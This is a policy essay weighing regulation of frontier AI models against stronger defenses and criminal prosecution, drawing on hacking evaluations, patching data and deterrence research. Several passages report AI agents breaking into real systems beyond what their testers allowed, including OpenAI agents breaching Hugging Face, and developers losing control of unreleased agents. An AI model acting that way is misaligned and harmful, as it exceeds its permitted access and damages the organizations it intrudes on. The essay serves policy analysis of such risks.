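The European Union already had rules on models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, with two more years to comply for models already on the market.

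Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. Under the June draft in Congress, which set fines at $1 million a day, a developer would have to be in continuous violation for more than a year and a half to owe a similar sum. However, the Senate negotiators were considering one stronger power than the Commission has, which was to approve models before release.

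The EU regulates potential targets as well. A 2022 directive requires organizations in energy, water, health and other important sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks and report attacks. But 23 of the 27 member states missed the October 2024 deadline to write it fully into national law, so European governments can also be slow to build defenses they have agreed on.

Europe has also felt pressure to compete. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but kept the timetable for general-purpose models. This put rules on models ahead of rules on uses, the opposite of the priority the US government had defended that year.

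## The case that the resilience argument serves to avoid regulation

When a government neither regulates AI developers nor pays for much defense, the victims of an attack bear most of the losses. Critics of the industry think some companies prefer this arrangement. They see the talk of resilience and of punishing misuse as a way to avoid regulation, and suspect that the companies would back these policies even if the policies barely reduced the danger.

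Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) make a gentler version of this objection in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They observe that technology companies use the word "resilience" when promoting their philanthropy and when arguing against regulation, which can make a technology seem inevitable and leave other people to adjust to it. But the researchers think resilience is worth rescuing as a serious idea, and they propose a way to measure what companies contribute to it.

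### Who gets the bill

Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $200 million a year each, or $1 billion in total. Suppose also that better defenses at utilities, hospitals and schools would give the same protection for $4 billion, which taxpayers and customers would cover. Spread over about 130 million American households, that is $31 each. The country would save $3 billion a year by choosing the rule. But each developer would save up to $200 million by persuading Congress to choose the defenses, which would pay for a lot of lobbyists, and no household would hire a lobbyist over $31. (The developers would save less if they could pass the cost of the rule on to their customers.)

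The economist Mancur Olson observed in 1965 that a few companies with a lot at stake organize much more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) uses his theory to explain why the food industry has so much more influence over food policy than people trying to lose weight.

The developers in this example would still prefer the defenses if they worked only half as well, because the extra damage would fall on other people. If developers had to compensate the victims, they would want whichever measure prevented the most damage for the money, even if it was a rule on themselves. A company's attitude to liability is therefore unusually good evidence of whether it argues for resilience to avoid regulation.

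Developers can also benefit from resilience measures that are promised but never carried out. Simons and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that individual organizations tend to spend too little on resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. The report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested." If Congress dropped a testing rule in exchange for defenses and then failed to fund them, developers would still have avoided the rule.

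### Moving the argument elsewhere

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. In the best-known theory of capture, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies ask for strict rules to keep newcomers out. Andreessen Horowitz suspects the large AI developers of doing this. Wei and colleagues also count it as capture when companies successfully lobby for rules that are too weak.

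Wanting to avoid regulation is a motive and regulatory capture is an outcome, so either can occur without the other. A company may lobby cynically and fail, or sincerely believe its argument and persuade a legislature to pass a bad law.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using rules against their competitors. Experts in 15 interviews brought up agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Some said companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. An AI ethics researcher described companies treating troubling uses as somebody else's business and in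 effect telling policymakers, "you should regulate it away from us."

A former congressional staffer pointed out that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their views. For example, a company can endow a professorship for a like-minded scholar or put that scholar on an advisory board. Legislators will then hear from that scholar more often than from an equally honest one who disagrees.

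The interviews show what well-informed outsiders believed, but they do not prove what companies intended. The sample was small and not random. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles and sorted them using a list of 27 mechanisms. They chose articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. None of these is about resilience, so resilience was probably not the industry's main argument in those years. The study did not try to measure how far capture had gone.

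Asking for more evidence is another way to delay a rule. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) present three quotations and ask readers to guess who said them. One is from a doctor who told Congress during the 1965 tobacco debate to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." The others are from a scientist who argued against climate action in 1990 and members of Congress who opposed California's first AI safety bill in 2024. The quotations do sound alike, but honest scientists who were unsure would say similar things, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove bad faith.

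A more revealing test is whether people who want evidence also support rules that would produce it. Casper and colleagues argue that legislators should pass such rules first, because developers can otherwise keep quiet about their failures. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta. Even so, they caution against treating everyone who makes this argument as one bloc.

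### How the plastics industry sold recycling

Chater and Loewenstein are behavioral scientists who spent years designing ways to help people use less energy, eat less and save for retirement. They now think this work unintentionally helped companies that opposed regulation. They distinguish the "i-frame," which treats a problem as one of individual behavior, from the "s-frame," which treats it as one of rules and institutions. They repeatedly found companies promoting the i-frame in public while lobbying hard over the rules.

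Plastic waste is one of their clearest examples. From the 1950s on, makers of cans, bottles and other packaging funded Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter campaign. In its most famous television ad, an actor in Native American dress paddles through polluted water to shore beside a highway, where a passenger throws a paper bag out of a car. The ad ends with the words "People start pollution. People can stop it." It blamed the passenger and left out the companies that made the packaging.

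The oil and plastics industries also promoted recycling. National Public Radio later found internal documents from the 1970s showing that the industries knew large-scale plastic recycling would never be economical. Over 40 years, Americans recycled less than 10% of their plastic.

Meanwhile, the food, beverage and packaging industries lobbied against measures that worked. After San Jose, California, banned plastic bags, the number in its storm drains fell by 89%. But ten states passed laws that stop cities from banning bags, which Chater and Loewenstein attribute to lobbying. These laws preempt city rules in the same way that an act of Congress can preempt state rules. Companies also fought laws that would have made them pay for the waste from their products.

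Resilience and upstream rules could be complements in practice but still compete for legislators' support, if AI policy follows the pattern seen in experiments on energy policy that Chater and Loewenstein cite. In one, by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who heard about a small nudge toward green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. Their support increased when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. A review of many such studies found a small effect in the same direction.

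Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, see the same pattern in AI. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and the companion service Character.AI reminds users that they aren't talking to a real person. Maitra and colleagues don't think these warnings are unreasonable in themselves, but object to companies relying on them instead of fixing the product.

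### Where the comparison fails

The plastics story applies to those warnings much better than to a hacked water utility. Most people who litter are ordinary customers who were careless with a wrapper, whereas the Monterrey intruder was committing a crime, and people blame criminals without an advertising campaign telling them to.

Most resilience measures also belong to the s-frame. A law that makes suppliers screen DNA orders, or makes utilities take their controllers off the internet, changes the system and doesn't depend on anyone's willpower. These measures do resemble the litter campaign in that someone other than the manufacturer does the work and pays for it.

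The evidence of bad faith is also weaker for AI companies. Internal documents showed that plastics companies knew recycling would fail. The three studies of AI policy draw on interviews, news reports and public statements, not on internal documents.

Finally, nobody has shown that a rule on frontier models works as well as San Jose's bag ban. The ban worked because the shops it covered were in the city, whereas a hacker can download a model released in another country. Companies therefore have a respectable reason to doubt rules on models, one the plastics industry didn't have when it doubted bag bans.

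### What the industry's defenders can say

Some people with no obvious stake in AI companies, including Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton, hold similar views, which is good evidence that an honest person can come to favor resilience. It is weaker evidence that the companies are honest, because a company that wanted to avoid regulation would quote scholars who agreed with it. Chater and Loewenstein were also honest, yet they think their research was useful to corporations.

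According to Tran's *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025), skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor combine adaptation with broader powers for the Federal Trade Commission, audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust action against AI companies. One test of a company that cites them on resilience is whether it also accepts these measures. If it fought all three, it would be adopting only the parts of their program that place no burden on it.

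Companies that support regulation have interests too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know they don't understand AI will turn to the dominant companies for help, and that those companies are not neutral. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. An economist told Wei and colleagues that such rules would be pointless for companies whose training runs cost a billion dollars, presumably because that cost already keeps most newcomers out.

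Both camps spend money on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in contributions ahead of the midterm elections, from donors including Anthropic, OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies make them sincerely, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

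Nearly every policy in this dispute benefits some of its supporters, so that benefit is weak evidence of their motives. Better evidence comes from cases where a company's stated beliefs conflict with its interests.

### What each explanation predicts

A company that sincerely thinks resilience works better than rules on models should still support it when asked to help pay for it. Losing interest at that point would suggest that the company mainly wants to avoid regulation.

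| Issue | Sincere judgment predicts | Avoidance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budgets | Lobbying for more prosecutors and investigators | Praise for enforcement but no effort to fund it |
| Developer liability | Acceptance, at least for the developer's own carelessness | Requests for immunity |
| Defense | Spending in proportion to the danger the company describes | Small sums, or free use of its own products |
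| Cheap upstream rules | Tolerance of disclosure and incident reports | Opposition even when compliance costs little |
| New evidence | A change of position when the danger grows | A change of position when the politics shift |
| Binding duties in general | Opposition to particular duties that seem ineffective | Opposition at every stage, from training to compensation |

Someone who sincerely compares AI to a hammer won't want the manufacturer held liable for every assault committed with one. But a toolmaker can be liable if the head flies off a badly made hammer. A developer that rejects liability even for its own carelessness is asking for better treatment than the hammer maker gets.

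Spending on defense can also be a misleading sign of a company's sincerity. Companies often provide it as credits for free or subsidized use of their own models, counted at list price. These credits can be very useful to a hospital's security team, but they cost the company less than their stated value and may win it a customer. A company would therefore have reason to offer them whether or not it believed the resilience argument.

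In a similar check, Simons and colleagues examined Microsoft's public documents for evidence that the company makes society more resilient to failures of AI agents. They found plenty on controlling an agent's identity and permissions and on tools that let customers supervise their agents, which Microsoft sells, but little on public reports of incidents. "Remediation" in the documents generally meant fixing computers, not compensating people whom an agent had harmed. They think comparisons like this could show where a company's safety measures match its product line and where they cost it money. They looked at only one company's published documents, so Microsoft may do more than it writes about.

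If a company refuses a rule that is easy to comply with, that is usually stronger evidence of its motives than if it accepts. Suppose a sincere company would accept a disclosure rule 80% of the time, and a company trying to avoid regulation would accept it 40% of the time, perhaps to look cooperative. Someone who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should put the chance that the company is sincere at 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2) if it accepts and 25% (0.2 ÷ 0.8) if it refuses. The percentages are invented, but refusal is the stronger evidence whenever most companies, counting both kinds together, would be expected to accept.

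OpenAI's change of position is harder to interpret. It had asked for relief from state laws, but sixteen months later, in July 2026, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* welcomed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The change may have been sincere, because models had become much more dangerous in the meantime. But pressure for regulation was also growing, and a company that expects a law would rather help write it. An expert who had been a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which requires little change from them and forces competitors to catch up.

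In early 2025, the danger and the political pressure moved in opposite directions, and OpenAI's requests to the government followed the politics. This is some evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid regulation, but it isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek's success may have persuaded OpenAI that strict rules would help China.

The clearest sign of avoidance would be a company opposing every binding duty on itself. It might say that testing rules are premature because nobody has misused the model yet, that customer checks invade privacy, that only the criminal should pay for the damage, and that taxpayers should fund the repairs. It might tell California to wait for Congress, then oppose the bill in Congress. A company that held all of these positions would have no obligations left, even though any one of them can be reasonable.

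### Why the motives are probably mixed

Many companies probably have mixed motives. A developer's security staff may support grants to water utilities because they fear an attack, while its lobbyists support the same grants because they give senators an alternative to a testing rule. It makes little sense to ask which reason is the company's true motive.

A venture capital firm's positions could also match its financial interests almost perfectly even if everyone there is sincere. Someone who thinks AI needs strict regulation is less likely to invest in it, and the firm is likely to hire policy staff who share its outlook. Chater and Loewenstein argue that executives' incentives virtually require them to promote the company's interests, whatever they personally think.

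No test of a company's conduct can reveal what its people believed. A company that uses the resilience argument to avoid regulation may accept a few small burdens to look sincere, since it knows journalists and legislators are watching. A company that believes the argument may oppose a bill only because it is badly written, and still appear to be avoiding regulation. There are too few large developers and major bills for an observer to average out such cases.

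Proof of a company's motive wouldn't show whether the policy it favors is good. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but their alarms still work. Motive matters more for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as a developer's estimate of what a testing rule would cost it. It matters much less for the claim that utilities can defend themselves without limits on models, because researchers can test those defenses.

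## Whether stronger defenses can replace limits on models

For stronger defenses to replace limits on models completely, defenders would have to finish their work before attackers got a dangerous capability, since no limits would delay its arrival. They would have to protect the weakest targets too, because attackers who can't get into a bank can try a school. They would also have to stop harms that don't involve misuse, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's systems during a test by the agent's developer.

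Stronger defenses could replace limits on models for some dangers and still fail against others. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, where researchers can measure both the attackers' models and how quickly defenders fix their systems.

### What a 90-day delay is worth

Suppose 1,000 computer systems share a flaw, and a new model will let almost anyone exploit it. Each day, defenders patch 2% of the systems that are still vulnerable. If the developer releases the model immediately, all 1,000 systems are exposed. Waiting 90 days gives defenders time to patch about 838 of them, leaving about 162 exposed (1,000 × 0.98⁹⁰).

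If defenders patch only 0.2% a day, a 90-day delay protects 165 systems and leaves about 835 exposed. To get down to 162 exposed systems, the developer would have to wait about two and a half years. A delay is therefore more useful where defenders work quickly, which makes delays and stronger defenses complements. A short delay does the least for the slow organizations that most need help.

The relation reverses when most targets are already secure, and security and delay become substitutes. If the owners had fixed 950 of the 1,000 systems before the model existed, a 90-day delay could protect at most 50, and it would protect about 42 if defenders fixed 2% of the remaining systems each day. Very fast patching also makes extending a long delay pointless. At 10% a day, defenders would almost certainly have fixed every system by the 90th day, so another day would add almost nothing.

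The example assumes that defenders know what to fix. A delay protects no one unless someone uses the new model to look for flaws and tells system owners what it found. The example also assumes a constant rate of patching. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, found that the number of systems affected by real vulnerabilities usually fell in a roughly straight line and then tended to level off. The last systems may therefore take much longer to fix than the formula suggests.

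### How long the head start lasts

Limits on closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, lose much of their value once somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Defenders can expect a head start roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, using two kinds of test described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first consists of 70 short tasks, some that a data analyst could manage and others that need a specialist with ten years' experience. On these, the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The second is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.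 GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

The research organization Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used this index to compare a newer model, GLM-5.3, with closed models. Mantell and Stewart reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026. The gap is smaller for general ability, where Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by counting the days since a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model.

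| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures show it narrowing from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range. AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos in April. According to Aspen Digital, a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models.

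After four to seven months (about 120 to 210 days), defenders in the worked example who patch 2% a day would have 89 to 14 systems left to patch, while those who patch 0.2% a day would have 786 to 657. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the progress of open-weight models had made it pointless to keep closed ones from attackers. He is about right for organizations that patch slowly, but several months make a large difference to those that patch quickly.

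When the head start ends, attackers get the capability cheaply and without safeguards. AISI estimated that one attempt at the long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, so the testers asked again.

Raschka found that the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a ban on American open-weight models would do little to limit attackers, who could download more capable Chinese models.

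### A hardened network falls

An organization could also try to become so secure that it no longer matters which model an attacker has. AISI's tests show how quickly that has become harder. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, though the test network was small and weakly defended.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and, unlike the earlier networks, has no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

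AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

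Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives three reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team is probably the most important, because an alert team would have had hours to notice the typical intrusion. With the safeguards off, the test is a poor guide to what a customer can do with the public version today, but a better guide to what an attacker could do with an open-weight model of the same ability. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, such a model would appear between about March and June 2027.

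GPT-6 Astra still failed against some targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular rates "Elite". The owner of a target that secure would have gained little from a delay in GPT-6 Astra's release, so in this case defense did substitute for limits.

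It is uncertain how long a well-defended company will stay well defended, so a limit on models that it doesn't need this year could be useful to it next year. Under OpenAI's own rules, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI wrote before GPT-6 Astra's release that it couldn't rule this out, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when that model launched in November.

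### One week of patching PHP

Two flaws that came to light in October 2026 offer evidence of how quickly real defenders respond, which simulations can't show. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Under certain conditions, they let a stranger run code on somebody else's web server.

Security researchers noticed bugs in the programming language PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team called Calif used AI to develop working attacks in 2026 and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. OpenAI said the team had identified one of the two flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another security company, Wiz, found both independently.

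The foundation released the fixes on October 21, four days after attackers began trying to exploit the flaws, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Attackers made millions of attempts, but as of October 22 German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. SC Media UK later published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

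The security company Bitsight then rechecked 9.47 million servers on which it had previously seen vulnerable versions of PHP. EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026) reports that 33.5% had a fixed version within a week, leaving about 6.3 million without one. The share was 68.6% among servers on versions that the PHP project still supports and 6.4% among those on older versions.

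In the worked example, owners of supported servers patched about 15% of those still vulnerable each day, while owners of older servers patched about 0.9%. At those rates, nearly all the supported servers would be patched within 90 days, but about 43% of the older ones would still be vulnerable. The true figure for older servers could be higher if patching levels off, or lower because some suppliers adapt the fixes to old versions, which a scan may not detect.

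Old versions are also very common. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, estimated that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run one too old to get an official fix. Even before the flaws became public, Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that the most common version in its sample, used by over 20% of the websites, was one the project had stopped supporting in November 2022. Bitsight saw faster updates where a hosting company managed PHP for its customers. This suggests that a government wanting quick results should contact a few hundred hosting companies before millions of website owners.

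The PHP case mostly supports the case for relying on defense. Defenders used AI to find a dangerous flaw, and nobody had to restrict a model to prevent a disaster. But they also relied on secrecy while the foundation prepared its fixes, which is itself a limit on who has dangerous information. They were also lucky that the attack was hard to carry out. With four days and 6.3 million unpatched servers, the outcome could have been much worse if the flaw had been easier to exploit or the attackers had had a more capable model.

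### The organizations that can't keep up

For most of 2026, officials saw more evidence that AI was helping defenders find flaws than that it was causing more break-ins. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a matching increase in exploitation.

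Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed their lower cost largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controls on models can be evaded, since attackers had found two ways around them. It also means ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the attacks. But organizations had known about these precautions for years without taking them, and an attacker who can try every weak target with little effort will find more of the organizations that haven't taken them.

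NCSC official Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, for example, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its own servers. Open-weight models do help some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the objection that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

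American water systems are probably among the slowest defenders. In August 2026, five US agencies urged them to take precautions, such as setting passwords, that had been good advice since long before chatbots existed. AI's role in that summer's breaches is unclear, so the breaches don't establish that a limit on models would have prevented anything.

### Screening DNA or restricting models

For biology, the main comparison is between screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting what models can do. Screening works regardless of which model, if any, the customer used, and it burdens legitimate researchers relatively little. Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of virology from a model could hinder students and scientists who are trying to fight disease.

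A government can also introduce screening much faster than it can secure 152,000 water systems, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers. However, screening has to cover nearly all of them. If only 80% of suppliers screen their orders, a careful attacker will look for one of the others. Screening also addresses only one step of an attack. Restrictions on models can make planning and problem-solving harder at every other step, even for an attacker who gets the material without placing an order.

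One measure can make another less valuable and still leave it well worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would try to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Limits on models would stop half of them, and screening would stop 90% of whoever remained. With neither measure, all 100 get through. Screening alone leaves 10, and both together leave 5. Adding the limits stops 50 people if there is no screening but only 5 if there is, so the two measures are substitutes by the economists' definition. The limits would still be worth keeping if each of those 5 people might start a pandemic.

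Remedies are also slower in biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before the public can get it. A release delay of a few months would therefore protect few people unless governments used the time for something quick, such as requiring suppliers to screen. The delay also may not last as long as it does for hacking, since AISI cautions that its estimate of the gap applies only to cyber capabilities.

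### When the developer's own agent is the intruder

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic methods, such as logging in with credentials left exposed.

Better security on the victims' side would have prevented some of these incidents, because defenses that stop human intruders also stop AI agents. Punishing misuse would not have helped, because no outsider had misused the models.

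Delaying a model's release doesn't help if the model escapes while the developer is still testing it. The estimates of the gap between open and closed models all start from a public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outside defenders may have no head start against an unreleased model. The most direct protection is for the developer to contain its agents, with controls like those OpenAI has since placed on its own training. These controls are limits on development that a utility or hospital can't provide from outside.

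### Where defense is enough

Stronger defenses could replace limits on models for organizations that are already very secure, and perhaps against much ordinary cybercrime. If criminals are using cheap open-weight models to exploit old weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses will do much more to stop them than a rule on frontier models. Even in these cases, somebody has to keep testing whether the defenses hold against newer models, which Zero Energy did not do.

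A much larger group can protect itself if it gets a few months' warning. This group includes companies that patch within days or weeks and websites whose hosting company patches for them. A staged release that gives defenders the model first helps this group far more than either a delay or a security budget alone.

A delay of a few months leaves most schools, small utilities and owners of abandoned web servers exposed, and so do defenses that a government recommends but nobody puts in place. These groups need money, or someone else to run their systems. Until they get one or the other, longer limits on models would give them some protection, but only as long as nobody publishes an equivalent model.

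In biology, screening should come first because it will still work after open-weight models catch up, but the possible losses are large enough to justify limits on models too. Defenses are the weakest substitute for rules on developers when a company loses control of its own unreleased agents.

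## Whether prosecuting misuse deters it

Stronger defenses protect only the organizations that install them, whereas criminal law could in principle protect everyone, including a water utility that never changed its passwords, by deterring attackers. But the threat of punishment prevents an attack only if the attacker thinks there is a real chance of getting caught.

### What a hacker expects to pay

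People choose crime much as they choose a job, Becker (1974) argued in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Someone commits an offense if it is worth more to them, after allowing for the risk of punishment, than the best other use of their time. Becker writes the expected utility of the crime as

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is how much the offender values each outcome. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to Y − pf. The crime stops paying once the expected punishment, pf, exceeds the gain.

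Suppose a hacker can make $50,000 from an attack, has a 0.3% chance of being convicted, and considers the prison sentence as bad as losing $2 million. The expected punishment is $6,000 (0.003 × $2 million), which leaves an expected profit of $44,000. Deterring this hacker would take a 2.5% chance of conviction ($50,000 ÷ $2 million), about eight times the current chance.

The chance of conviction needed to deter a hacker also depends on how long the attack takes. If it takes months in which the hacker could have earned $20,000 honestly, the crime brings in only $30,000 more than honest work, and a 1.5% chance of conviction is enough to deter it. An AI model that does the same work in an afternoon eliminates most of those lost earnings, which raises the required chance back toward 2.5%.

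A legislature could instead raise the sentence, but with a 0.3% chance of conviction, the punishment would have to seem as bad to the hacker as losing almost $17 million. In Becker's model, if offenders were indifferent to risk, a government could save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing them very harshly. Adding years to the sentence for AI-assisted fraud without hiring any investigators follows the same logic.

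The evidence suggests that prosecuting misuse does not deter it. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the chance of being caught deters far more than even very harsh punishment. One reason is that criminals know little about the sentences for particular crimes. Tyler (2025) also ranks certainty first, then the speed of punishment, then its severity.

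Some of the best studies compare people who faced different penalties for similar crimes. As Nagin recounts in *Deterrence*, California's "three strikes" law set a minimum of 25 years in prison for a third serious conviction. People with two serious convictions were arrested about 20% less often than a similar group with only one, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In Florida, researchers found no clear drop in offending when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. But in an experiment with people who owed court fines, many paid when failing to do so would almost certainly lead to a short jail term.

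Nagin's later work specifies that the certainty of arrest is what deters people. Those who are arrested can lose their jobs and their families' respect whatever the court decides. The National Institute of Justice says there is no evidence that a higher chance of conviction increases deterrence. The 2.5% in the example therefore shows roughly how large the gap is, but reaching it would not reliably stop hackers.

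Most of this research concerns street crime, and hackers may respond differently. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) reports that people sentenced in U.S. federal courts for crimes involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web were more likely than other defendants to have a college degree (22.4% against 5.8%) and had shorter criminal records. Such people have more to lose from an arrest. But these figures cover only people who were caught, and a hacker in a country that tolerates attacks on foreigners may go unpunished.

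### How often the police catch anyone

The best-known estimate of how often cybercrime leads to arrest comes from *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), published by the think tank Third Way. The paper divides roughly 900 arrests in the United States in 2016 by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received. The result is about 0.3%, or 0.05% if only one victim in six reports the crime. By comparison, police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes.

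The estimate is rough as well as old. The arrests were mostly for hacking, while the complaints also covered ordinary online fraud. An arrest may not lead to a conviction, and one arrested person may have hundreds of victims. In December 2025, for example, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people accused of defrauding more than 600 Americans.

England and Wales have better, more recent figures. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* counts the offenses that led to a charge or a court summons, so the number of victims per offender doesn't distort the rate. Many people never report these crimes, so the table also uses estimates from a household survey by the Office for National Statistics.

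| Offenses in England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Charges | Offenses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fraud | 5,530 | 1,225,778 | 0.45% |
| Fraud, survey estimate | 5,530 | 4.2 million | 0.13% |
| Recorded computer misuse, such as hacking | 61 | 55,576 | 0.11% |
| Computer misuse, survey estimate | 61 | 692,000 | 0.009% |
| Other recorded crimes with a victim | 283,836 | 4,470,694 | 6.3% |

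Some of the charges are for crimes from earlier years, and agencies other than the local police don't have to report their results. The survey also leaves out attacks on businesses. Even so, at the recorded rate for computer misuse, a hacker in the example would face an expected punishment of only about $2,200.

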